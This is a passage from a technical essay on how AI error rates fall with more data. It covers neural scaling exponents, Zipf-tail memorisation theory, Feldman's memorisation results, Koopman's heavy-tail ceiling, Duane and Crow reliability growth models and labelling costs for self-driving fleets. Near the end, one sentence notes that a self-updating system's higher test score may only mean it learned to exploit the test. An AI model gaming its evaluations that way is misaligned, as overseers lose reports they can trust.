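where D counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The data exponent is 0.28, and later work puts it higher. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit has a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) obtained 0.35 on a different collection of web text.

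In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for computation. They fitted power laws without a floor, although they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from whether the fitted curve includes a floor. When the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues is applied to a model so large that its size no longer matters, the part of the loss above the floor falls by 57% between one and ten billion tokens. The total loss falls by only 21%, from 2.88 to 2.28. A power law without a floor, fitted to those two totals, would have an exponent of 0.10, very close to Kaplan's. Both exponents can describe the same curve, so an exponent is hard to interpret without knowing whether the fit included a floor.

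The exponent also depends on the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts it from how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text, and from how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.185, which agrees with the learning curves of trained models.

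Here is Mobileye's calculation with each of these exponents in place of 0.1:

| Exponent from | a | Data needed for a 10,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | 10^42 times |
| Mobileye's example | 0.1 | 10^40 times |
| WikiText | 0.185 | 4 × 10^21 times |
| The Chinchilla paper | 0.28 | 2 × 10^14 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 9 × 10^10 times |

None of the rows in the table is a forecast. In the last two rows, the exponent applies only to the loss above the floor, and the total loss could never fall by a factor of 10,000. Extrapolation is unreliable even over much shorter ranges. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and found that it predicted poorly for runs with up to 50 times the computation.

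Mobileye's figure is therefore a bad estimate, but its conclusion holds even with a larger exponent. At a = 0.366, Waymo's 447,000 hours would still have to grow to about 4 × 10^16 hours, which a million cars would need more than four million years of continuous driving to collect. More of the same mixture of data won't make a car 10,000 times safer if similar exponents apply to its failures.

### Why loss is not a failure rate

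It is doubtful that such exponents apply to failures, because most of them describe a language model's loss. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. Suppose a sentence could equally well continue with any of three words. A perfect model gives each a probability of one third, so its loss is ln 3, or about 1.1, even though it has made no mistake. The floor of 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of this unpredictability in text. By contrast, there is a right answer to whether a person is in the road, so a detector's miss rate could in principle get close to zero.

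Loss also changes smoothly, while a failure usually depends on a threshold. If a detector's score for a person on the ground rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and the car reacts to scores above 0.5, a small improvement in loss turns a miss into a detection. A rise from 0.05 to 0.45 improves the loss far more, but the car still doesn't react. On the full dataset, DriveGPT's loss stopped improving at around 94 million parameters, but a model with 163 million parameters still had about 8% fewer collisions.

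That example is encouraging because driving improved more than expected from the loss. But rare failures can decline less than expected, because they barely affect an average. An exponent for overall loss, or even for overall collisions, is a poor guide to how quickly a particular rare failure becomes less frequent.

### The march of nines

Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, gave a much gentler rule in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Patel. He called making a system reliable a "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three.

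This is consistent with a power law only if the data gained per unit of work grows exponentially, by a factor of 10^(1/a) from each nine to the next, or about 2,150 at a = 0.3. If every example took the same work, each nine would take that many times as much work as the one before. Larger fleets and automatic labelling reduce the work per example, but seldom by so much. When Meta brought in AI verifiers for SAM 3, the second phase of labelling added 28 times as many pairs as the first. At a = 0.3, 28 times the data cuts error by a factor of about 2.7, which is less than half a nine.

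Better sensors, a better network or better-chosen examples can also reduce error without more data. Karpathy, speaking loosely and without giving measurements, recalled that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there. At a = 0.3, gaining two nines from data alone would have taken almost five million times as much data, and gaining three would have taken ten billion times as much. Tesla's training set can hardly have grown that much, so if his recollection is roughly right, most of the improvement must have come from something other than more of the same data.

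## Why rare cases make error fall slowly

A learning exponent measures how slowly error falls but doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that there is a long tail of rare situations. If a model can handle only situations that appeared in its training data, its remaining errors come from those that haven't appeared yet, and the long tail contains many of them.

### A learner that only memorises

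*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) presents about the simplest model that captures this. Each example belongs to one of infinitely many situations, and situation i occurs with probability p_i. The learner stores the correct answer for every situation it has seen, and fails on any situation it hasn't.

Situation i causes an error on the next example only if none of the n training examples belonged to it, which has probability (1 − p_i)^n, and the next example does, which has probability p_i. Adding this up over all situations gives

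expected error = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

Ecologists use the same sum for the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species.

How fast the sum falls depends on how the probabilities are spread. In a Zipf distribution, p_i is proportional to i^(−s), where i is the situation's rank from most to least common. The tenth most common situation is a hundredth as likely as the first when s = 2, but about an eighteenth as likely when s = 1.25, so rare situations make up more of the total probability when s is smaller.

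After n examples, the table contains nearly every situation with a probability well above 1/n and hardly any with a probability well below it. The boundary is at the rank where i^(−s) is about 1/n, which is i ≈ n^(1/s). The error is roughly the combined probability of everything beyond that rank. Summing i^(−s) from there to infinity gives something proportional to i^(1−s), so

error ∝ (n^(1/s))^(1−s) = n^(−(s−1)/s).

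The learning exponent a is therefore (s − 1)/s, which is 0.5 for s = 2 and 0.2 for s = 1.25. Cutting error tenfold takes 100 times as much data when s = 2 and 100,000 times as much when s = 1.25. The table gives the error from the full sum.

| Training examples | Error at s = 2 | Error at s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 2.7% |

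We can sort the situations into bands, where each situation is a tenth as likely as those in the band before. With s = 1.25, each band has about 6.3 times as many situations as the previous one, so its total probability is about 63% as large. Collecting ten times as much data fixes the errors in roughly one more band, which leaves about 63% of the error.

If the number of situations is finite, the power law eventually ends and error falls exponentially. Hutter saw this with the words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. Error followed a power law for a while and then fell faster. A car fleet's error would fall that fast only after the fleet had encountered nearly every kind of situation on the road.

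The same sum describes software when programmers remove each fault at its first failure. If n is hours of testing and p_i is the failure rate of fault i, (1 − p_i)^n is nearly e^(−p_i n), which gives the earlier formula for software, which falls roughly as k/t in large programs. Hutter gets the matching 1/n decline when probabilities shrink exponentially with rank, which puts the same number of situations in every band. Repairs are perfect in both models, so the Zipf learner improves more slowly only because it has more rare situations to learn.

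### From a table to a network

Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a picture of deep learning and doesn't know whether its link between s and the learning exponent holds elsewhere. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same exponent from less artificial assumptions. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, such as facts or skills, and that the network learns the most frequently used pieces first. Needing many examples to learn each piece doesn't change the exponent. If every piece takes 100 examples instead of one, the network does as well as a memoriser with a hundredth of the data. At s = 1.25, its error is about 2.5 times that of a memoriser with the same amount of data.

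They tested this on 500 artificial tasks with s = 1.4. In each task, a network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the network learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent. The total error fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponent of 0.29, although the error on each task stayed high and then dropped suddenly.

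Other theories agree on the exponent but not on how general it is. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of skills from percolation, the mathematics of how random clusters form, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds that networks classifying artificial data built from layered rules also reach the exponent (s − 1)/s, though only after a long early phase. When the task is to predict the next token, however, the frequency of rare features doesn't affect the exponent. The paper suggests that the layered structure of language determines it instead, so a small learning exponent doesn't prove that the data has a heavy tail.

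### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Engineers often limit memorisation so that a network learns general patterns. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why this reduces accuracy on long-tailed data. He defines a model as having memorised an example's label if it gets the example right when trained on it but probably would not have done so otherwise.

Suppose a training set of n images contains a single picture of a person in a dinosaur costume. Such pictures might make up about one in n of all images, in which case learning from this one will help with later ones, or they might be so much rarer that the model will never encounter another. One example isn't enough to tell which is true. In a long-tailed distribution, the groups with a frequency near 1/n together make up a sizeable share of the data, so a model that ignores its one-off examples loses accuracy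 on all those groups. To get close to the best possible accuracy, the model has to memorise its one-off examples, including the ones that turn out to be useless.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 samples from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their group. A learner that fails to fit these samples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is around 15% for ten classes of equal size.

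If a model is too simple to memorise rare cases, its error can stop falling even as more data is added. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, in *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures*, studied two equally common classes, one of which includes a rare group that looks more like the other class. If the rare group makes up a tenth of its class, a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary gets at least about 5% of all cases wrong, however many examples it is trained on. A classifier that can treat the rare group separately has no such limit. Networks small enough to run in a car are far more flexible than a straight line, but their capacity is limited too.

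According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but it is still unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

### Noise from ordinary driving

The memorising learner needs only one example of each rare case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in May 2026 that a trained network may need far more, because common cases keep disturbing what it has learned about rare ones.

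Their network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly after each example to reduce the error on it. In their model, 90% of examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, as when a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Each example records only one of these answers. Even when the network has learned that both are equally likely, a "left" example pushes its parameters one way and a "right" example pushes them back. These pushes average to zero, but their running total wanders at random.

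A rare case with probability p always pushes in the same direction. After T examples its total push, the signal, is about pT. The random pushes add up to about √(T/d) in that direction, where d is the number of dimensions of the input, since a random push in many dimensions has only a small part in any one of them. Dividing the first by the second gives

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ p√(Td).

To learn the case reliably, the network needs a ratio of at least about 1, so T has to be at least about 1/(d p²).

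With d fixed, the network now learns from T examples only the situations with a probability above roughly 1/√T, whereas the memoriser learns those above 1/T. The network therefore does about as well as a memoriser with √T examples, which halves the exponent to (s − 1)/(2s). The exponent is 0.25 for s = 2 and 0.1 for s = 1.25, where a tenfold cut in error takes ten billion times as much data.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The network has a single hidden layer, though Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks do even worse. It trains by plain gradient descent, one example at a time, although they say that small batches behave similarly. The rare cases are unrelated and each has an arbitrary answer, so learning one doesn't help with the next.

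The dimension d also affects the number of examples required, by more than the 1/p² rate alone would suggest. If a case occurs once in a million examples and d = 1,000, learning it requires a billion examples, in which it appears a thousand times. With d = 1,000,000, a million examples are enough, even though the case appears only once, and noise no longer adds to the requirement. In this model, noise slows learning only for cases rarer than about 1/d.

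Adaptive optimisers, which many developers use, rescale the updates to each parameter and can also help a network learn rare skills sooner. In one of the models in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the number of training steps needed to learn the nth most common skill with this kind of optimiser is proportional to n, far fewer than if it grew in proportion to the skill's rarity. The network still can't learn an arbitrary answer that is missing from its data.

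Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that s = 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.1, close to the value they consider usual for large models. This match is weak support because measured exponents for language models vary widely and their argument does not require s to be 1.25. They also treat s = 2 as typical of natural language, but Hutter found that word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with s close to 1.

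Hutter had also added noisy labels to the memorising model, and the exponent did not change. The two results are compatible because Hutter's table has a separate entry for each situation, so uncertainty about one can't affect another. A network uses the same parameters for many situations. The more it keeps rare and common cases separate, the closer it should come to Hutter's exponent.

### The curse of rarity

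Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, made a related argument about noise. A training algorithm estimates from a batch of examples which way to change the parameters. Suppose only a fraction p of the data is informative about dangerous events, and the rest contributes nothing on average but adds noise. Under their assumptions, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of one from only the informative examples. If those examples make up a millionth of the data, the variance is at least a million times as large. Apart from the role of d, Mobileye's 1/p² and the memoriser's 1/p also differ by a factor of 1/p.

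The variance grows in proportion to 1/p. The paper describes this growth as exponential in rarity because it defines rarity as the number of zeros in 1/p. One assumption, that informative and uninformative examples produce updates of similar size, fits best at the start of training, when the parameters are still random.

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) says that it isn't essential whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. That is right for a single kind of event, because only its own probability enters the calculation. But the shape of the tail affects how fast total error falls, since it determines how many kinds of event remain to be learned.

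Training mainly on the rare events, the obvious remedy, is difficult in driving. Liu and Feng warn that standard methods for rebalancing data cope with ratios of common to rare events of up to about 1,000 to one, while those in driving often exceed a million to one. Deciding which examples count is also hard. Crashes alone are not enough, because a planner needs near misses to learn which actions would have avoided a crash.

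### What targeted data can speed up

Mobileye's model implies that targeted data can restore the memoriser's faster exponent but cannot improve on it, though Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not state this.

When d = 1,000, ordinary training needs about a billion examples to learn a case that occurs once in a million. If engineers notice the case when it first appears, after about a million examples, they can raise its share of the training mixture to 1% by repeating it or generating variations. It then stands out from the noise after very few appearances, so the car fleet has to supply about a million examples instead of a billion.

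Targeting makes a rare case easier to resolve once it has been found, but doesn't make it appear any sooner. Discovering a case with probability p still takes about 1/p examples, so overall error falls with the exponent (s − 1)/s. At s = 1.25, cutting error tenfold still takes 100,000 times the exposure. If thousands of rare cases have to share the training mixture, each gets only a small part of it, but training can reuse examples as often as necessary, which takes more computation but no more driving. A data engine can improve on the memoriser's exponent only if it learns about cases that its fleet hasn't encountered.

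### Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling

Koopman argued in 2018 that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible for autonomous vehicles to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing (*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* summarises the position paper). In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) gives an example of two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles.

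Suppose two cars start testing with the same failure rate, one surprise per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles, so in the same billion miles it meets only about 1% of them. Even after engineers fix every kind it met, the second car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

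The unseen-case sum gives the same figure for the second car. It also shows that the "ceiling" is a long flat stretch. If all surprises were equally rare, the failure rate would barely change for tens of billions of miles and then fall quickly, whereas with a Zipf tail it falls slowly from the start.

Koopman restated the argument in 2026. He says companies have learned that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, and what matters is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all. In the meantime, companies rely on people who advise the cars remotely. This works only if a car detects that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly these situations. Larger fleets also encounter more edge cases, so dangerous incidents can become more frequent even if the rate per mile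 stays the same.

### How many surprises can one fix cover?

Koopman's second car looks hopeless partly because the example treats all 100,000 surprises as unrelated, when real ones often share a cause. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain or construction zones. Better data on yellow clothing might help the system detect both a child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest, even though they look like two separate edge cases.

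The effect on the second car can be very large. The table shows what happens if its surprises fall into equal groups, each with a common cause, and engineers remove that cause the first time any surprise in the group appears.

| Surprises per cause | Separate causes | Miles per surprise after a billion test miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 million |
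| 1,000 | 100 | 22 billion |

In the last row, each cause produces a surprise once per 100 million miles, which makes the second car equivalent to the first. Sharing helps little until the fleet can expect to meet most causes at least once, and then it helps greatly. The figure of 22 billion miles also depends on every fix being perfect. If each fix removed only 90% of its cause's failures, the figure would be about 10 million miles.

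Some evidence suggests that trained models have shared structure. Michaud and colleagues found that language models usually get better at predicting a given token at several different model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle combinations it has not seen. But a network may keep failing on a case that needs several skills until it has learned all of them. Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign may be such a case.

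Pretrained models offer another way to avoid waiting for a fleet to encounter each rare situation. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours because they bring general knowledge with them. They hope that models trained on large collections of images and text could give cars similar knowledge, though they warn that these models can hallucinate. A model trained on internet photographs may have seen people in dinosaur costumes even if the fleet never has. Such outside knowledge removes some situations from the sum before the first mile. It helps most with things that people often photograph or describe, which may not be the things that cause crashes.

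Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reply that the long tail is huge but that software such as their Meteor agent can enumerate it by naming kinds of scenario. Naming a kind of scenario lets engineers treat many surprises as one problem and search old recordings for it, instead of waiting for the same failure to happen again.

Mobileye has an advantage in collecting these recordings. It says that more than 8 million vehicles upload data to it every day. If each drove 30 miles a day, the fleet would encounter an event that occurs once in 100 billion miles about every 14 months. A large fleet shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of miles needed. It helps only if the cars upload a recording of the event and the software recognises it as a failure.

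### What would decide between them

Engineers could settle much of this by logging surprises and counting repeats. Before any fixes, each of Koopman's cars would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The first car would log 100 kinds about ten times each, while the second would log nearly 1,000 kinds with only about five repeats. Engineers can keep counting repeats after making fixes by running the old software on new recordings.

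Ecologists studying unseen species face a similar problem, and their simple estimate applies here. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of surprises. If a log of 1,000 surprises includes 400 kinds that appear only once, about 40% of future surprises will be of a new kind. The rate at which this share falls as the miles add up gives a direct estimate of (s − 1)/s.

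A count of the kinds of rare failure depends on how people define a kind, and a company could make its tail look short by using broad categories. "Partly hidden pedestrian" might cover one cause or fifty. Engineers can check a category by training on some of its examples and testing on others that look different. If the failure rate falls on those too, the examples share a cause and belong together. If it falls only on near-copies of the training examples, the category covers several problems.

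Once the kinds of case are reliably identified, their frequencies can also test Mobileye's theory of noise. DriveGPT's learning exponent of about 0.10 would correspond to s = 1.11 if its network learned like Hutter's memoriser, and to s = 1.25 if noise halved the exponent. A more direct test is to train two copies of a network on the same recordings, one with the original mixture and the other with the known rare cases made more common. If noise holds the first copy back, the second should master many rare cases that the first saw but did not learn. Cases missing from the recordings should stay about as hard for both.

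## Reliability growth laws from engineering and how they compare with learning curves

Decades before researchers fitted a power law to deep networks, hardware engineers found one relating a machine's failure rate to the time spent testing and fixing it. Under simple assumptions, its exponent is the same as the memorising learner's.

### Duane's straight lines

Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, compared five kinds of complex machines that General Electric was still developing, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. Engineers fixed the causes of failures as testing went on. For each machine, Duane calculated the cumulative failure rate, which is the number of failures so far divided by the test time so far, and plotted it against test time on logarithmic axes. The points for each machine fell close to a straight line, and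 the slopes were very similar.

If N(t) is the number of failures by time t, a straight line with slope −g means that N(t)/t = k t^(−g). Multiplying by t gives

N(t) = k t^b, with b = 1 − g.

The cumulative rate still counts failures whose causes engineers removed long ago. The current failure rate is the slope of N(t),

λ(t) = k b t^(b−1),

which is b times the cumulative rate. The growth rate g is 0 for a machine that never improves, and a larger g means faster improvement.

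Duane's law was simply a line fitted to data. In the 1970s, Larry Crow of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) developed it into a statistical model, now called the Crow-AMSAA model. In this model, failures occur randomly and independently, at an average rate given by the formula for λ(t). Engineers can therefore estimate g from the failure times, calculate the uncertainty of the estimate, and test whether the formula fits.

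The US standards agency gives a small example in NIST's *Duane plots*. A test lasted 1,500 hours, with failures at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. Crow's estimate for N failures at times t_i in a test of length T is

b = N / Σ ln(T/t_i).

If failures are spread evenly over the test, the logarithms average about 1, so b is about 1 and there is no growth. Failures bunched near the start make the logarithms larger and b smaller. Here the logarithms add up to 12.42, so b = 8/12.42 = 0.64 and g = 0.36. NIST instead divides 7 by 12.42 to correct a bias in small samples, which gives g = 0.44 and a mean time between failures of 333 hours at the end of the test.

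However, eight failures are too few to estimate g precisely. Under Crow's model, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.72, so the data are consistent with no improvement.

### What a tenfold improvement costs

If the failure rate is proportional to T^(-g), where T is total test time, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/g) times as much total test time. The expression for learning curves is the same, with their exponent a in place of g.

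| Growth rate g | Test time for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 billion times |
| 0.3 | 2,150 times |
| 0.4 | 316 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 46 times |

NIST says that virtually all reliability improvement tests have a growth rate between 0.3, for a minimally effective programme, and 0.6, close to the best that engineers achieve. A British guide, the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, gives a usual range of 0.35 to 0.5 and recommends planning with 0.4. It associates 0.1 with projects that pay little attention to reliability during development. The command and control software that Littlewood and Strigini tabulated has a growth rate of about 0.53, which is within NIST's range.

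One of the manual's examples overstates reliability growth because it compares a cumulative average with a current value. In the example, g = 0.4, and extending a test from 100 hours to 9,000 raises the mean time between failures from 60 hours to 600, a tenfold gain for 90 times the testing. The 60 hours is the cumulative average. The current value after 100 hours of testing was already 60/0.6, or 100 hours, so the gain is sixfold.

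For rare failures, a small difference in g greatly changes how much testing is needed. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, applies Crow's formula to a self-driving car that must reach one death per 100 million miles. The car needs about 4 trillion miles of testing if g = 0.5 and about 10^21 miles if g = 0.3. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, assumed the growth rates and the starting failure rate instead of fitting them to driving records, so these figures show how sensitive the answer is to g but are not forecasts.

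The cumulative failure rate may also stop falling. In *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, Jones re-examines 56 failures that Crow used as an illustration. Fitting a line by Duane's method gives g = 0.28, but Crow's estimate is only 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.12, which is consistent with no growth. A handful of failures in the first few hours strongly influence Duane's line because, on logarithmic axes, they span as much of the chart as hundreds of later hours. The cumulative rate was 0.147 per hour at the seventh failure and 0.135 at the fiftieth, more than 300 hours later.

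Jones, a NASA engineer, argues that systems usually have a burst of early failures and then fail at a constant rate. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones finds that the failure rate fell in ten of 14 sets of test data, to 17% of its initial value on average. But that initial value is based only on the time of the first failure. A machine that never improved would seem to improve by this measure almost two times in three, because the first failure usually comes sooner than the average gap between failures. Ten of 14 is therefore weak evidence of improvement, although the drops are larger than luck alone would usually produce.

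### Where the growth rate could come from

According to ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a manual for software that fits these models, no underlying theory predicts the parameters of Duane's law in advance. A long tail of failure types would provide such a theory.

Suppose that failure type i occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−s), as in a Zipf distribution, and that engineers remove each type perfectly the first time it appears. No type then causes more than one failure, so N(t) is just the number of distinct types seen by time t. As with the memoriser's situations, testing has by then revealed roughly the types down to rank t^(1/s), so

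N(t) ∝ t^(1/s).

Comparing this with N(t) = k t^b gives b = 1/s, and therefore

g = 1 − 1/s = (s − 1)/s.

This exponent equals the learning exponent of Hutter's memoriser. The current failure rate is the probability of meeting a type for the first time, which is the same unseen-case sum that gives the memoriser's error.

With s = 2, for example, the memoriser encounters about 138 different situations in its first 10,000 examples and about 1,380 in its first million. A hundred times as many examples contain ten times as many different situations, so b = 0.5. Its average error over the first 10,000 examples is 1.38%, and its current error is half that, or 0.69%, as in the earlier table.

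On this reading, the usual growth rates of 0.3 to 0.6 correspond to values of s between about 1.4 and 2.5. Crow's later work offers some support for the idea. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a 1983 model in which Crow assumed that the first appearances of failure types follow a power law, as they would in a Zipf tail. But this was an assumption, and a low growth rate doesn't prove that a machine has a heavy tail of failures, because engineers who fix things slowly or badly also get a low g.

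The usual reliability growth rates are much higher than many of the learning exponents measured for neural networks, such as DriveGPT's 0.10. Part of the gap arises because the growth rates describe failures, while DriveGPT's exponent describes loss, which includes the unpredictability of traffic. Hardware engineers also study each failure and change the part responsible, while DriveGPT's developers added more ordinary driving data. A data engine targets failures, as hardware engineers do, but relies on retraining, as DriveGPT's developers did, so neither exponent can be assumed to apply to it.

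### Fixes that only partly work

The derivation assumed perfect fixes, which are rare. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, distinguishes a repair, which restores a broken machine to its earlier state, from a fix, which changes the design so that the failure happens less often. Fix effectiveness is the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of failures from a given cause. It averaged 0.70 in past programmes, with programme averages ranging from 0.55 to 0.85, although the handbook says software fixes may do better.

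Engineers also leave some causes alone, for instance in parts bought from another company. Let m be the share of the initial failure rate that comes from causes they are willing to fix, and d the average fix effectiveness. If testing eventually reveals all those causes and each gets one fix, the share of the original failure rate that remains is

1 − m d.

If engineers leave the causes of 20% of the failure rate alone and fix the causes of the other 80% with an effectiveness of 0.7, the share of the initial rate that remains is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Untouched causes account for 20 of those 44 percentage points, and incomplete fixes account for the other 24. The mean time between failures can therefore rise to at most 2.3 times its initial value, however long testing continues. The handbook calls this limit the growth potential.

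A tenfold improvement would need m × d to be at least 0.9. The handbook advises against planning on an m above 0.96. At that limit, 18% of the failure rate would remain even if d were 0.85, the highest effectiveness in the handbook's historical range. In its records, initial reliability averaged 30% of mature reliability, with a range of 15% to 47%, so most programmes improved the mean time between failures by a factor of two to seven. A ten-thousandfold reduction by finding and fixing alone therefore looks very ambitious.

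The limit assumes one fix per cause, but engineers can return to a cause whenever it produces another failure. If each fix removes 70% of what is left, two fixes leave 9% and three leave under 3%. Repeated fixes lower the failure rate of every known cause to about 1/t, where t is the total test time so far. Roughly t^(1/s) causes have been seen by then, so the total failure rate still falls as t^(1/s − 1). Imperfect fixes therefore leave the failure rate higher than perfect ones would, but they don't change g as long as later fixes work as well as earlier ones.

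With training data, later fixes may not work as well as earlier ones. In the first section's invented example, the first batch of images (60% to 15%) has an effectiveness of 0.75 and the second (15% to 8%) only 0.47. If the effectiveness keeps dropping, the failure rate from each cause approaches its own floor. More data may not fix some causes at all. If a camera can't pick out a person in fog, more pictures from the same camera won't help, and that share of the failure rate stays until the company changes the sensor.

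### Test time and training examples

The memoriser is tested and trained on every example, so t can count either tests or training examples. A company with a fleet of cars has to count them separately. It can train on reused recordings or thousands of artificial scenes, which may lower the failure rate without any new driving. It can also collect millions of uneventful miles that teach the model almost nothing. If the company plotted a growth curve against miles, both the improvement in the first case and the lack of improvement in the second would appear to be effects of driving more miles.

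Fleet size distorts the curve too. Suppose retraining takes a month and each car drives 5,000 miles in that time. Ten cars cover 50,000 miles before they get the fix, and 1,000 cars cover five million. Failures appear sooner in the larger fleet, but its failure rate may fall more slowly per mile because it drives more miles with known faults. The National Research Council's panel raises a broader concern about growth models, that test time often predicts reliability poorly.

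### What counts as a repair

Reliability growth models that track separate failure types usually assume that fixing one type doesn't affect the others. Retraining a machine learning model can fix many types at once or bring back old ones, so the failure rate may fall faster than one would expect from how quickly failure types are discovered, or it may rise.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless think the models are usable for AI if "repair" includes retraining, a revised policy or a tighter gate, meaning a check that must approve an action before it takes effect. Retraining may help the system recognise a person on the ground, while a tighter gate may make the car stop and ask for remote help whenever it is unsure. Both can lower the failure rate, but the gate does so without improving the detector, and it may make the car less useful. A growth rate that combines the two is therefore a poor measure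 of how much the data helped.

One proposal is to record the model version with every failure and compare the failure rate before and after each change. For systems that update themselves, the proposal treats every retained update as a repair that needs independent testing, partly because a higher test score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test. In one experiment, researchers attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and kept retraining it. Its accuracy could fall and then recover, a pattern that a power law with a single growth rate cannot reproduce. Models that included the mix of attacks and the training settings tracked the failures better.

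Rare failures make it hard to compare versions of a system, because each version produces so little data. If a car fails once per million miles and the company releases a new version every million miles, each version has about one failure, so nobody can tell a good update from a bad one. Fitting one curve across many versions avoids this problem, but only by assuming that they all improve at the same steady rate.

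### New models and new roads

Crow's curve is smooth, but real reliability grows in steps, as the National Research Council points out. The difference hardly matters when the steps are small and frequent, but after a major redesign, the British manual says engineers should choose a new starting point for the line. The Department of Defense allows a restart only if the test environment introduces a new set of failure types, or if the engineering effort has changed so much that it amounts to a new programme. Tesla's replacement of separate detection and planning software with a single network would be a reasonable case for a restart, as would a new set of sensors. A company that draws one line through several generations of hardware and software will credit data collection with improvements that came from better designs.

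The driving conditions also have to stay the same, because reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use, as a National Research Council panel concludes. The panel gives the example of a system that engineers test and fix at low temperatures and then test at high ones. Its failure rate may rise even though it has fewer faults than before. A car fleet's failure rate could likewise rise if the fleet expands from dry suburbs to a snowy city, or fall without any improvement in the software if the fleet adds a lot of easy motorway driving.

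The panel accepts growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It opposes using them to predict future reliability without thorough validation, which it expects would usually show that the models fail beyond the very near future. At g = 0.4, forecasting a tenfold improvement means extending the line to 316 times the exposure already recorded, and few cars would keep the same sensors and software and drive the same roads for that long.

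## Choosing which data to label: active learning against random sampling

A car fleet records far more driving than people can label, so somebody has to choose which frames to label. The simplest method is to pick frames at random. Active learning uses a model or a rule to choose them instead. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much better it is than random sampling, partly because they often tested it on datasets with hardly any rare cases.

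### The labelling arithmetic

Suppose a person on the ground appears in one frame in 10,000, and engineers want 1,000 examples. With random sampling, annotators have to review about ten million frames. If the engineers instead use a retriever, which is software that searches the recordings for likely examples, and one in ten of the frames it returns shows a person on the ground, annotators review only 10,000. At ten cents a frame, labeling costs $1,000 instead of $1 million.

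In general, let p be the share of frames that show the case, q the share of the retriever's picks that show it, and r the share of all such frames that the retriever finds. Collecting k examples then takes

k/q labels and k/(p r) recorded frames.

Random sampling takes k/p labels, so the retriever reduces the number of labels by a factor of q/p, which is 1,000 here. It doesn't reduce the amount of driving, because the fleet still has to record 10 million frames, or 20 million if the retriever finds only half of the cases.

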